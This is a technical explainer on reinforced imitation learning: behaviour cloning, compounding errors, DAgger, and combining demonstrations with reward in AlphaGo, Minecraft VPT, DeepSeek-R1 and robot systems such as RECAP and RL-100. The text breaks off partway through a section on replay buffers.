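# Reinforced imitation learning: how policies trained on demonstrations and reward outperform their experts, and whether they can be trusted from behaviour alone

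## Learning from demonstrations, learning from reward, and why they are combined

Reinforced imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a program to act from two sources: recordings of an expert doing the task, and a reward that scores the program's own attempts. Imitation learning on its own trains the program to copy what the expert did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning on its own, the program tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes both as ways for a human to give feedback, by judging the program's behaviour or by showing it the right behaviour. Engineers combine them because copying tends to fail once the program reaches situations unlike those the expert showed, and trial and error can take a very long time to produce a success to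 learn from. The combined program can also outperform the expert it copied.

### The basic terms

*Event2Reward* (2026) uses a test in which a robot arm must push a plug into a socket. The arm starts with the plug in its gripper and has at most 190 steps to align and insert it. The attempt succeeds only if the plug sits fully in the socket.

At every step the arm is in some *situation*, called a state in the technical literature, which includes what the cameras show, where the joints are and how hard the plug is pressing on something. An *action* is one small movement of the gripper. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives a probability to each action a in each situation s. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. The *expert*, or demonstrator, is the person or program whose behaviour is recorded, and a *demonstration* is one recorded run of situations and actions.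 For robot arms the expert is often a person steering by remote control. An expert need not be good at the task, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow any policy to be the expert in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

*Reward* is a number that arrives after each step, and it can be zero nearly all the time. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, in *RL Token*, trained robots to insert chargers and Ethernet connectors, and the only reward was a human supervisor's verdict at the end of each attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *return* is the total reward over an attempt, or episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

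return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.37 if the plug goes in after 100 steps and about 0.15 if it goes in after 190. Discounting therefore rewards faster insertion, even though the supervisor judges only success.

A reward given only at the end doesn't show which of the 190 movements led to the result. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company behind *RL Token*, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up badly. The usual remedy is a *critic*, a second network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the plug touches the rim of the socket slightly off centre. The critic estimates a return of 0.2 for pushing and 0.6 for sliding sideways, and the policy picks each half the time, for an average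 of 0.4. The *advantage* of an action is its estimated return minus that average, which is +0.2 for sliding and −0.2 for pushing. Training on reward makes the action with the positive advantage more likely.

Say that training moves the policy from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of sliding. The *KL divergence* measures how far it has moved from the old policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

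Here that is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that had zero probability under the old one. Many methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalize large departures from the initial policy.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Each recorded situation serves as a question, the expert's action serves as the correct answer, and the network learns to predict the answer. In its most basic form, as Foster and colleagues set it out, the loss is the share of recorded steps on which the policy picks a different action from the expert. That count changes in jumps, which makes it awkward for training a network, so practitioners often use the log loss over the N recorded steps:

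L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss for a step is 0.11 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. For an arm whose movements vary continuously, the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements can serve as the loss instead.

An *imitator* is a policy trained on demonstrations alone, without reward. It picks up the expert's pauses and fumbles along with the skill. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call the idea that such a policy might beat its expert a common point of confusion; in general, it isn't designed to. Cloning trains a policy quickly and directly, while learning from reward often takes thousands or millions of steps of interaction.

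### How small errors add up

The arm's mistakes affect what it has to do next. A push at the wrong angle leaves the plug wedged against the rim, and if the expert never wedged it there, no demonstration shows how to free it. By contrast, a network that mislabels one photograph in a thousand will make about 0.19 errors on average in a batch of 190, because a mistake on one photograph does not change the next.

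It is possible to work out how bad this can get. Say that the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, that the attempt lasts T steps, and that every wrong step costs 1. Until its first mistake the imitator has done just what the expert would have done, so it is still on familiar ground, and the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε. After that, assume the worst, which is that it goes wrong on every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on down to 1. The expected cost is at most

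ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows roughly as the square of T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 190 it comes to about 18 wrong steps, nearly a hundred times the figure for the photographs. Doubling the attempt to 380 steps raises it to about 72.

The result goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and is usually quoted as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT², where J is the total cost and π* is the expert. This version has no factor of one half because it lets the errors cluster at the start, where they do the most harm. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow this fast on some problems. But the bound is a worst case, and the loss depends heavily on how the task is scored. If the plug task gives a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the imitator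 cannot lose more than 1 in total, and its success rate falls short of the expert's by at most εT, which is 19 percentage points in the example.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, training on more laps from a human driver did not make the cloned driver fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and it would get stuck there.

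### DAgger: labels where the learner goes

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it run. The expert then labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. These examples are added to the existing data, a new policy is trained on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The training data now includes situations like the wedged plug, labelled with the right action. In the kart game, each round added about one lap, or 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the driver never fell off.

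The bound also improves. If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake with 5 extra steps, the figures above give 5 × 190 × 0.001, or just under 1, compared with 36 from the εT² bound. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because a low error rate may be harder to reach in the learner's messier situations than in the expert's. The benefit disappears if a mistake can't be undone, such as bending a pin of the plug, because u is then as large as T.

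DAgger also requires a lot from the expert. In its original form, people must label actions while the learner controls the machine, which *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes as a safety risk on real robots. Letting a person take over is safer but requires that person to attend to one robot, so the paper's system requests help only when measured contact forces deviate from predictions. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), people use handheld controllers to correct the robot as it attempts tasks such as folding boxes. After each round, the developers combine the corrections with all earlier data and train a new policy from scratch.

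Interactive correction is not always necessary. Foster and colleagues proved that log-loss cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty when the expert is deterministic and a single network that can represent the expert is used at every time step. The number of demonstrations needed then grows linearly with T if each step has its own reward, and does not grow with T if the total reward has a fixed range. A DAgger-style method cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policy class.

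This guarantee relies on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is feasible for chess moves, but a gripper movement will always be off by some fraction of a millimetre. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and the physical system is stable. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% a step grows about 10,000-fold in 190 steps, enough to turn a thousandth of a millimetre into a centimetre. This too is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found no penalty for longer tasks when they tested a simulated walker with continuous movements.

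One helpful practice that robot builders had already adopted is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short run of movements and carries out several before the next observation. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), long enough chunks keep the accumulated error limited in stable systems, however long the task. Making fewer decisions cannot fully explain this benefit, because *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that decide at every step, but using slightly outdated information, do about as well. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error.

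### When reward is rare

A policy that learns from reward practises in the situations that its own behaviour produces, so its training includes wedged plugs from the start. But its first success can take a long time to reach. Suppose the plug task had 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and only one sequence put the plug in. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a policy that picks at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, which would take roughly four months at ten seconds each. Until it succeeds, every return and every advantage is zero, so the policy has no signal to learn from. An imitator that picks the right action 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its attempts. It is a poor policy, but it succeeds about once in eight attempts, which is often enough for it to improve by learning from reward.

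An alternative is to reward the arm for getting closer to the goal, but such a reward can be hard to design. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) addressed tasks where the goal is easy to state but distance from it is hard to measure well. The arm got +10 when the plug was within a small tolerance of its place in the socket, and demonstrations supplied the guidance that the reward lacked. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) shows one reason that rewarding progress is difficult. Its reward for progress along the direction of insertion carried almost no information about how to rotate the connector, and the policy trained on it rarely got the connector aligned.

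The same work measured what human help contributes within three hours of training on connector insertion. The success rate was 45% without live corrections and 35% without live corrections or demonstrations. Some learning was therefore possible from reward alone, though this learner still had a hand-designed task structure to help it. A variant that learned only from its newest attempts reached 5%.

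Demonstrations in the training data do not guarantee success. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on a task with a real plug and a yes-or-no reward. An existing system, SERL, was given 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 0 of 50 trials after eight minutes of training. Their own system, AutoSERL, used its one demonstration to steer the arm back whenever it strayed or got stuck, and succeeded in 50 of 50 trials with the steering switched off. Eight minutes is very short and the set-up did not vary between attempts, so SERL's zero probably reflects slow learning more than an inability to learn. Demonstrations are also sometimes unnecessary. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, where failures do no damage, with a carefully designed reward and no real-world demonstrations. The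 policy succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks that were not in its training.

### What "beyond the expert" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different achievements, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

One way a policy can outperform its expert is by earning a higher return in the same situations. For example, a human operator can insert a plug into a socket in its usual position, but the policy does it faster or succeeds more often. Xu and colleagues report this kind of improvement, with policies that are faster than human remote control on some tasks. It is the easiest kind to check because the expert and the policy can start from the same positions and be scored with the same reward.

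Another is competence in situations that nobody demonstrated, such as a socket mounted at a new angle. Even a policy trained only on demonstrations can have this, provided that the new situations resemble the demonstrated ones in the ways that matter. The expert might have done just as well at the new angle, so one has to test the expert there too before calling the policy better.

The strongest claim is that the policy solves tasks the expert could not. Suppose a task requires such a tight fit that every remote-controlled attempt fails. The demonstrations then contain no complete solution to copy, so the missing part has to come from something else, such as reward, a better body or more computing time. This claim can be hard to separate from wider competence when the expert is a program. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator of a slow algorithm can handle far larger problems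 than the algorithm could manage in practice. The imitator may still give worse answers on the small problems that both can solve.

A policy can also succeed in one sense and fail in another. A robot arm that inserts a part in half the operator's time may be unable to complete the task if someone turns the socket by ten degrees.

"Reinforced imitation" is also a loose term that covers several algorithms. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a method that adds a reward for resembling the expert to a sparse task reward, and drops the resemblance reward more and more often as the success rate rises. The learner could have moves that the expert lacked, such as diagonal steps on a grid where the expert moved only along rows and columns, so resembling the expert perfectly would have held it back. Some other methods keep the demonstrations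 in the pool of experience throughout reward training, some infer the reward from them, and some freeze a policy trained by imitation and learn a small correction to it. AlphaGo, the Go program, took perhaps the most direct route, first learning to imitate human games and then training on wins and losses.

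## Starting from an imitator and then training it on reward

The most common way to combine demonstrations with reward is to set the network's starting weights by behaviour cloning and then train the whole network on reward. This avoids the long wait for a first success, since even a clumsy imitator sometimes inserts the plug. But nothing in the basic method preserves the copied skill during reward training, which can erase much of it if done carelessly.

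### Human games and self-play in AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the only reward is the result at the end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play the game.

The team began with an imitator, a 13-layer network trained to predict the next move using about 30 million positions from online games between strong human players. It picked the human's move in 57% of positions outside its training data.

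Next, the team copied the imitator's weights into a new network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If the network won a game, training made all its moves in that game slightly more likely, and if it lost, slightly less likely. This signal is crude because lost games also contain plenty of good moves, but good moves are more common in wins, and over enough games the difference adds up. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. An earlier network that had only copied people won 11% against Pachi, but it differed in other ways too, so the win rate against the imitator is the better measure of what reward training added.

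The self-play network then produced 30 million more games, and the team used one position from each to train a critic that predicts the winner. In matches, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. On a single computer, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

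Although the reward-trained network was the stronger player, the search worked better when the imitator proposed the candidate moves. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one.

A year later, DeepMind stopped using human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used search during training as well as in matches. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

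Go suits this approach unusually well because every game produces a winner, and therefore a reward, even when both players move at random. A computer can also easily play millions of games. A robot learning to insert a plug would rarely earn a reward by moving at random, and it can't easily make millions of attempts.

### What goes wrong at the hand-over

Cloning trains a policy but not a critic. If reward training relies on a critic, that critic often starts from random weights, so its early estimates are close to noise. Suppose the imitator has correctly learned to slide the plug sideways 90% of the time when it touches the rim, and pushes the other 10%. The untrained critic estimates a return of 0.1 for sliding and 0.3 for pushing. The policy's average estimated return is then 0.12, which gives pushing an advantage of +0.18 and sliding an advantage of −0.02. The update makes the policy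 push more, so it wedges more plugs in its next attempts. The critic will improve as results come in, but by then it may be learning from the attempts of a damaged policy.

AlphaGo's self-play stage largely avoided this because it used the actual result of each game. Another remedy is to train the critic before the policy changes, but the critic's estimates will still be poor for actions that are rare in the data. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, warn that repeated updates can push a robot policy towards such actions and make its performance collapse.

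Good estimates do not prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on one skill erases another. The same weights produce the policy's behaviour in every situation, so an update that improves how the arm picks up the plug can also change what it does at the socket. If none of the current attempts reach the socket, the rewards will not reflect the damage. By the time the arm can pick up the plug reliably, it may no longer be able to insert it.

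One way to limit forgetting is to keep copying the expert during reward training, with less weight as time goes on. *Demonstration-augmented policy gradient*, or DAPG, does this. It begins with behaviour cloning and then updates the weights in the direction

g = Σ ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a) + Σ ∇log π(a | s) · w

where the left-hand sum runs over the policy's own attempts and the right-hand sum over the demonstrations. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in situation s. The left-hand sum is ordinary training on advantages. In the demonstrations, the expert's action always becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on w. As *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, a robotics paper of 2022, sets out, w decays exponentially to zero. If it started at 0.1 and fell by 5% a round, it would halve about every 14 rounds and be down to 0.0006 after 100. The expert's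 influence is strong while the policy is fragile and has almost vanished by the time the policy might have something better to do.

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DAPG on a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen. A person wearing a sensor glove provided 25 demonstrations of each task. Reward training from scratch could solve the tasks only after engineers carefully redesigned the reward, and it produced odd movements that coped badly with variation. DAPG needed as little as a thirtieth of the experience and moved more like a person. According to *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied DAPG to real hands, the simulated policies performed better than the demonstrations while keeping their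 style.

The gains were largest close to where the policy had practised. In a pilot study for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy for the ball task practised on a strip of table 0.3 metres wide and succeeded there more than 95% of the time, compared with 69% when the strip was 0.5 metres wide. The fading term is not always essential. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* reports high success rates both for DAPG and for cloning followed by reward training without that term.

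### A test of forgetting in Minecraft

The clearest test of how much harm forgetting does comes from OpenAI's work on the video game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to clone human players from online videos, but the videos do not record which keys the players pressed. The team paid people to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of this play to train a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained an imitator on the labelled video.

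The imitator had many skills but was not very good at any of them. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained a version of it on reward to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. This requires a long series of items, including wood, a crafting table, stone tools, a furnace, smelted iron and finally diamonds, and the model earned a reward for each new item.

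Starting from random weights, the policy earned almost no reward. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and even a policy that attacked half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Starting from the imitator, the policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces but never smelted the iron. Baker and colleagues think that the imitator was too unlikely to smelt, even with the materials in hand, for the policy to learn it through reward training. They solved this by first cloning behaviour from a narrower set of videos about the early part of the game. After reward training, this version made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%, so the policy did better than they did on the iron pickaxe and diamonds but worse on the diamond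 pickaxe.

All these imitator-based runs penalized the KL divergence between the current policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy. When the team removed the penalty from the best version, progress stopped after about 100,000 of the planned 1.3 million games. The policy collected logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and little else. Baker and colleagues infer that, while learning to chop wood, it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe before making one had earned any reward. This is one experiment in one game, but the policy stalled at the point their explanation predicts.

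DAPG's extra term pulls the policy towards the expert's recorded actions in the situations the expert reached. The usual KL penalty, which developers also use as a safety measure, instead compares all the action probabilities of the new policy and the imitator in the situations the new policy reaches. It needs no demonstrations at this stage, but it protects skills needed in later situations only indirectly, through the weights they share with earlier skills. It also cannot supply a skill that the imitator never had, as the unsmelted iron shows.

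### Language models with and without demonstrations

Developers train language models in much the same order. They first train a *base model* to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, which is behaviour cloning. They usually then train it on demonstrations of good answers, and then on reward.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried training a model without those demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, which they called R1-Zero, directly on verifiable rewards, mainly for correct final answers and programs that passed tests. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

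Their training method did not need a critic, so it avoided the problem of an untrained one. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's estimate. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, before a final rescaling. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 15% of the time will get at least one of 16 answers right in 93% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, it will do so in under 2% of groups.

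R1-Zero skipped the demonstrations of reasoning, but its base model had already learned from a great deal of human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. Researchers disagree about whether reward training then taught R1-Zero anything new or only made rare successes common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the main model, R1, the team started with a few thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning and then trained on reward. They next trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly filtered answers from their own models, and finished with another round of reward training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, barely ahead of R1-Zero.

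The scores between stages show more clearly what the demonstrations did. Right after the opening demonstrations, the model scored only 59.0% in the competition, well below R1-Zero, and the reward training that followed raised its score to 74.0%. On a test of following instructions, the demonstrations alone brought it to 71.7%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. In this case, the demonstrations mainly taught the model how to present its work and follow instructions, while most of its skill at competition mathematics came from elsewhere.

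Most published recipes still train on demonstrations before reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training first on worked reasoning, then with reward on problems with checkable answers, then in further stages for general use. The smaller Qwen3 models learn mainly from the outputs of larger ones, so their expert is itself a policy trained on reward. The Allen Institute for AI also trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models (2025) on demonstrations before reward, and it released versions trained on reward directly from the base model so that researchers can study the difference. Companies that keep their models closed publish much less about how they train them.

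### Labelling actions as good or bad

Robots can't easily use DeepSeek's group method. A language model needs only some computing time to attempt the same question sixteen times, but for a robot to practise folding the same shirt sixteen times, someone has to crumple it the same way before each attempt. A robot's failures are also expensive, so developers want it to learn from old attempts as well as new ones.

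Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, deals with both problems by turning reward training back into a kind of imitation. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) applied it to a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, they fine-tuned it on demonstrations of that task, then improved it through rounds of practice.

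Each round starts by estimating advantages. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, 0 on success and a large negative number on failure. A critic learns from completed attempts to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of n steps is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where V(oₜ) is the critic's prediction from what the robot observes at step t. Say that the critic predicts 300 more steps to fold a shirt. The robot works for 50 steps, and the critic now predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because those 50 steps did the work of 70. Had the critic predicted 270, the advantage would be −20.

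The system then labels the data with the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the correction always gets the positive label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since people do not always make the best move.

The model now trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. It learns to predict which movements go with each label, much as an image generator learns which images go with the word "cat". At run time, the label is always set to positive, and the critic is no longer needed.

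A small example shows why this can produce a policy that outperforms its data. Suppose the records contain 100 moments with the plug on the rim. In 50 the arm slid, and 40 of those slides got a positive label. In the other 50 it pushed, and only 10 of those pushes got one. A plain imitator of these records would slide half the time. With the positive label as input, the policy copies only the 50 positively labelled moments, so it slides 80% of the time. The next round of practice then produces better data, and the process can repeat.

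There is a close link to the KL penalty. In any one situation, the policy that best balances advantage against a penalty of β times the KL divergence from an old policy π₀ is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β)

If sliding and pushing each start at 50%, with advantages of +0.2 and −0.2 respectively, and β = 0.2, the probability of sliding rises to 88%. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. RECAP replaces the exponential factor with the probability that the action earns a positive label, so it also reweights what the old policies did and stays close to them. RECAP uses this method instead of an ordinary policy gradient partly because its model generates movements in a way that makes the exact probability π(a | s) hard to compute.

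To counter forgetting, RECAP also restarts both the policy and the critic from their original pre-trained weights in every round, then trains them on the enlarged dataset. The data carries over what the robot learned in earlier rounds, while small changes to the weights cannot accumulate across rounds. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift.

The method was tested on a two-armed robot that made espresso drinks, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Each task took between 5 and 15 minutes. Compared with a model trained only on the pre-training data and task demonstrations, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, for espresso and for a varied set of laundry. It also cut failures by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. According to Physical Intelligence's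 announcement, the espresso success rate also more than doubled. If it ended above 90%, it must have started below 50%, so failures must have fallen at least fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of about half.

For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. The success rate passed 90% in the first round, so the second mostly made the robot faster. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. In a separate test, the team laid a shirt out in a way that often defeated the earlier model and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

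RECAP also did better than two alternatives on the T-shirt task, including PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. All the methods trained on the same recorded data, but PPO is designed for fresh data from the current policy, so this comparison is weak evidence of how PPO would do if it could collect its own. The robot also practised and was tested in the same setting, and people still had to judge the results and reset the scene. The long runs, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home, are some evidence of reliability beyond short tests.

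### Improving on recordings before practising live

Lei and colleagues' RL-100 keeps the policy gradient, and most of its design is meant to make each update safe. Its policies are much smaller than Physical Intelligence's model, and each one learns a single task. They are *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into a movement over several small steps.

Training has three stages. The policy first imitates people who steer the robot by remote control. It then improves *offline*, from recordings, over several cycles. Finally, it practises on the robot for a short time and learns from its newest attempts.

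The offline stage contains most of the protection against a bad hand-over. A critic trains on the recordings before the policy changes at all. The policy then improves through PPO's clipped objective,

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If ε is 0.2 and the action was a good one, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the action has become 20% more likely. The system applies this to every small step that produces a movement, with the same advantage for each.

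Before adopting a new policy, the system also runs it inside a learned model of the task, adds up the critic's estimates, and accepts the policy only if the total beats the old policy's by at least 5%. This check and the policy update rely on the same critic, so an error in the critic can distort both. After the accepted changes, the robot attempts the task, and the system adds these attempts to the recordings and retrains the policy by imitation on the whole collection. Lei and colleagues say that this retraining keeps the policy from losing complex skills. Live practice then starts with the critic from the offline stage instead of a randomly initialised one.

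The main results show where the gains came from. Each single-task figure is the success rate over 50 attempts, and the imitation column reports whichever of two imitation-only baselines did better on average.

| Task | Imitation | After offline stage | After live practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Towel folding | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Box folding | 48% | 96% | 100% |
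| Average of all eight tasks | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

The offline stage added 24 percentage points on average and live practice about 8. Live practice still took 39.5 hours of robot time, compared with 45.3 for the offline attempts. Collecting the 804 demonstrations took 12.5 hours. These totals seem to cover seven of the eight tasks, since they match the paper's per-task averages only when divided by seven.

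The headline result of 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts combines two versions of the policies. The original version succeeded in 450 of 450 attempts across all eight tasks. A faster version, which produces each movement in one step, succeeded in 550 of 550 across seven. The team did not run the faster version on one part of the orange-juicing task, for safety reasons. Most tasks had only 50 attempts per version, and a policy with a 2% failure rate would still succeed in all 50 about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, where the faster version succeeded 250 times in a row.

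RL-100 also compares its robot directly with the expert who recorded the demonstrations. In the time the expert took to push a T-shaped block into position 17 times, the robot did it 20 times and a beginner 13 times. This is the plainest kind of improvement, a higher return on the same task, and the reward explicitly favoured reaching the target quickly.

The policies were no longer perfect outside the training conditions. Without retraining, they succeeded in 90% of attempts on average when the team changed things such as the surface, the shape of the towel or the material to pour. With a new container for the pouring task, the robot succeeded in only 60% of attempts, even after one to three hours of additional training.

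## Using demonstrations during reward training

AlphaGo's self-play training never went back to the human games. Other methods keep using their demonstrations throughout reward training, as DAPG does with its copying term, which fades as training proceeds. The critic can learn from the recordings, or the learner can start attempts from useful points in them. A person can also add new recordings by taking over during practice.

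### Demonstrations as stored experience

Many methods keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps on which the networks train repeatedly. Each entry holds a situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. The critic learns by moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best next action. It makes no difference to this target who chose the action a, so the critic can learn from an expert's steps as well as the learner's own. Suppose a demonstration of the plug task ends in success. The critic learns a value of 1 for the last step, then 0.99 for the step before it, then 0.98, and so on back to the start. The learner then has a trail of rising values to follow before it has ever inserted a plug.

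The maximum is the weak point. If the expert always slid the plug to the right, the critic can only guess the value of sliding left, and the maximum picks the highest guess. The critic then passes any error in that guess back to its estimates for earlier situations.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this by adding a margin loss. Their program, DQfD, plays Atari video games. It has no separate policy network and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. For each demonstrated step, the extra loss is

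L = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a*, a)] − Q(s, a*)

where a* is the expert's action and the margin m is 0.8 for every other action and 0 for a* itself. Say that the critic estimates 1.0 for the expert's action and 0.9 for the only alternative. The loss is then 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, and it reaches zero only when the alternative's estimate is at least 0.8 below the expert's. This holds down the guesses about untried actions and makes the program imitate the expert from the start.

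DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates and then begins to play. It eventually replaces its own old steps with new ones, but it never deletes a demonstration. It also trains more often on steps where the critic's estimate was far off, which automatically adjusts the share of demonstrations in its training data. In the hardest games, that share rose as training went on.

A person played each of 42 games between 3 and 12 times. DQfD beat the person's best score in 14 games, while a program that only imitated the person did worse than the person in all 42. A similar program without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with DQfD. However, the standard to beat was low in some of the 14 games, including Breakout and Pong, because the person played much worse than the program without demonstrations.

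The margin loss does not weaken during training. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, point out that this can prevent the program from improving on the demonstrator. The 14 games show that improvement is still sometimes possible, perhaps because the loss applies only to recorded steps and does not constrain the program elsewhere.

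RLPD, a later method introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), drops both the margin loss and the initial training on demonstrations. It draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience. Twenty demonstrations of the plug task, which contain at most 3,800 steps, would make up less than 4% of a typical batch if they shared one buffer with 100,000 steps of practice. A very large collection of mediocre recordings can instead crowd out new experience, and progress stalled when Ball and colleagues loaded such a collection into a single buffer. The exact share matters little, but half gave the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance.

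Without a margin loss, RLPD needs another way to control guesses about untried actions. It uses *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed overall size. The estimate then cannot exceed the size of the weights w in the critic's last layer:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

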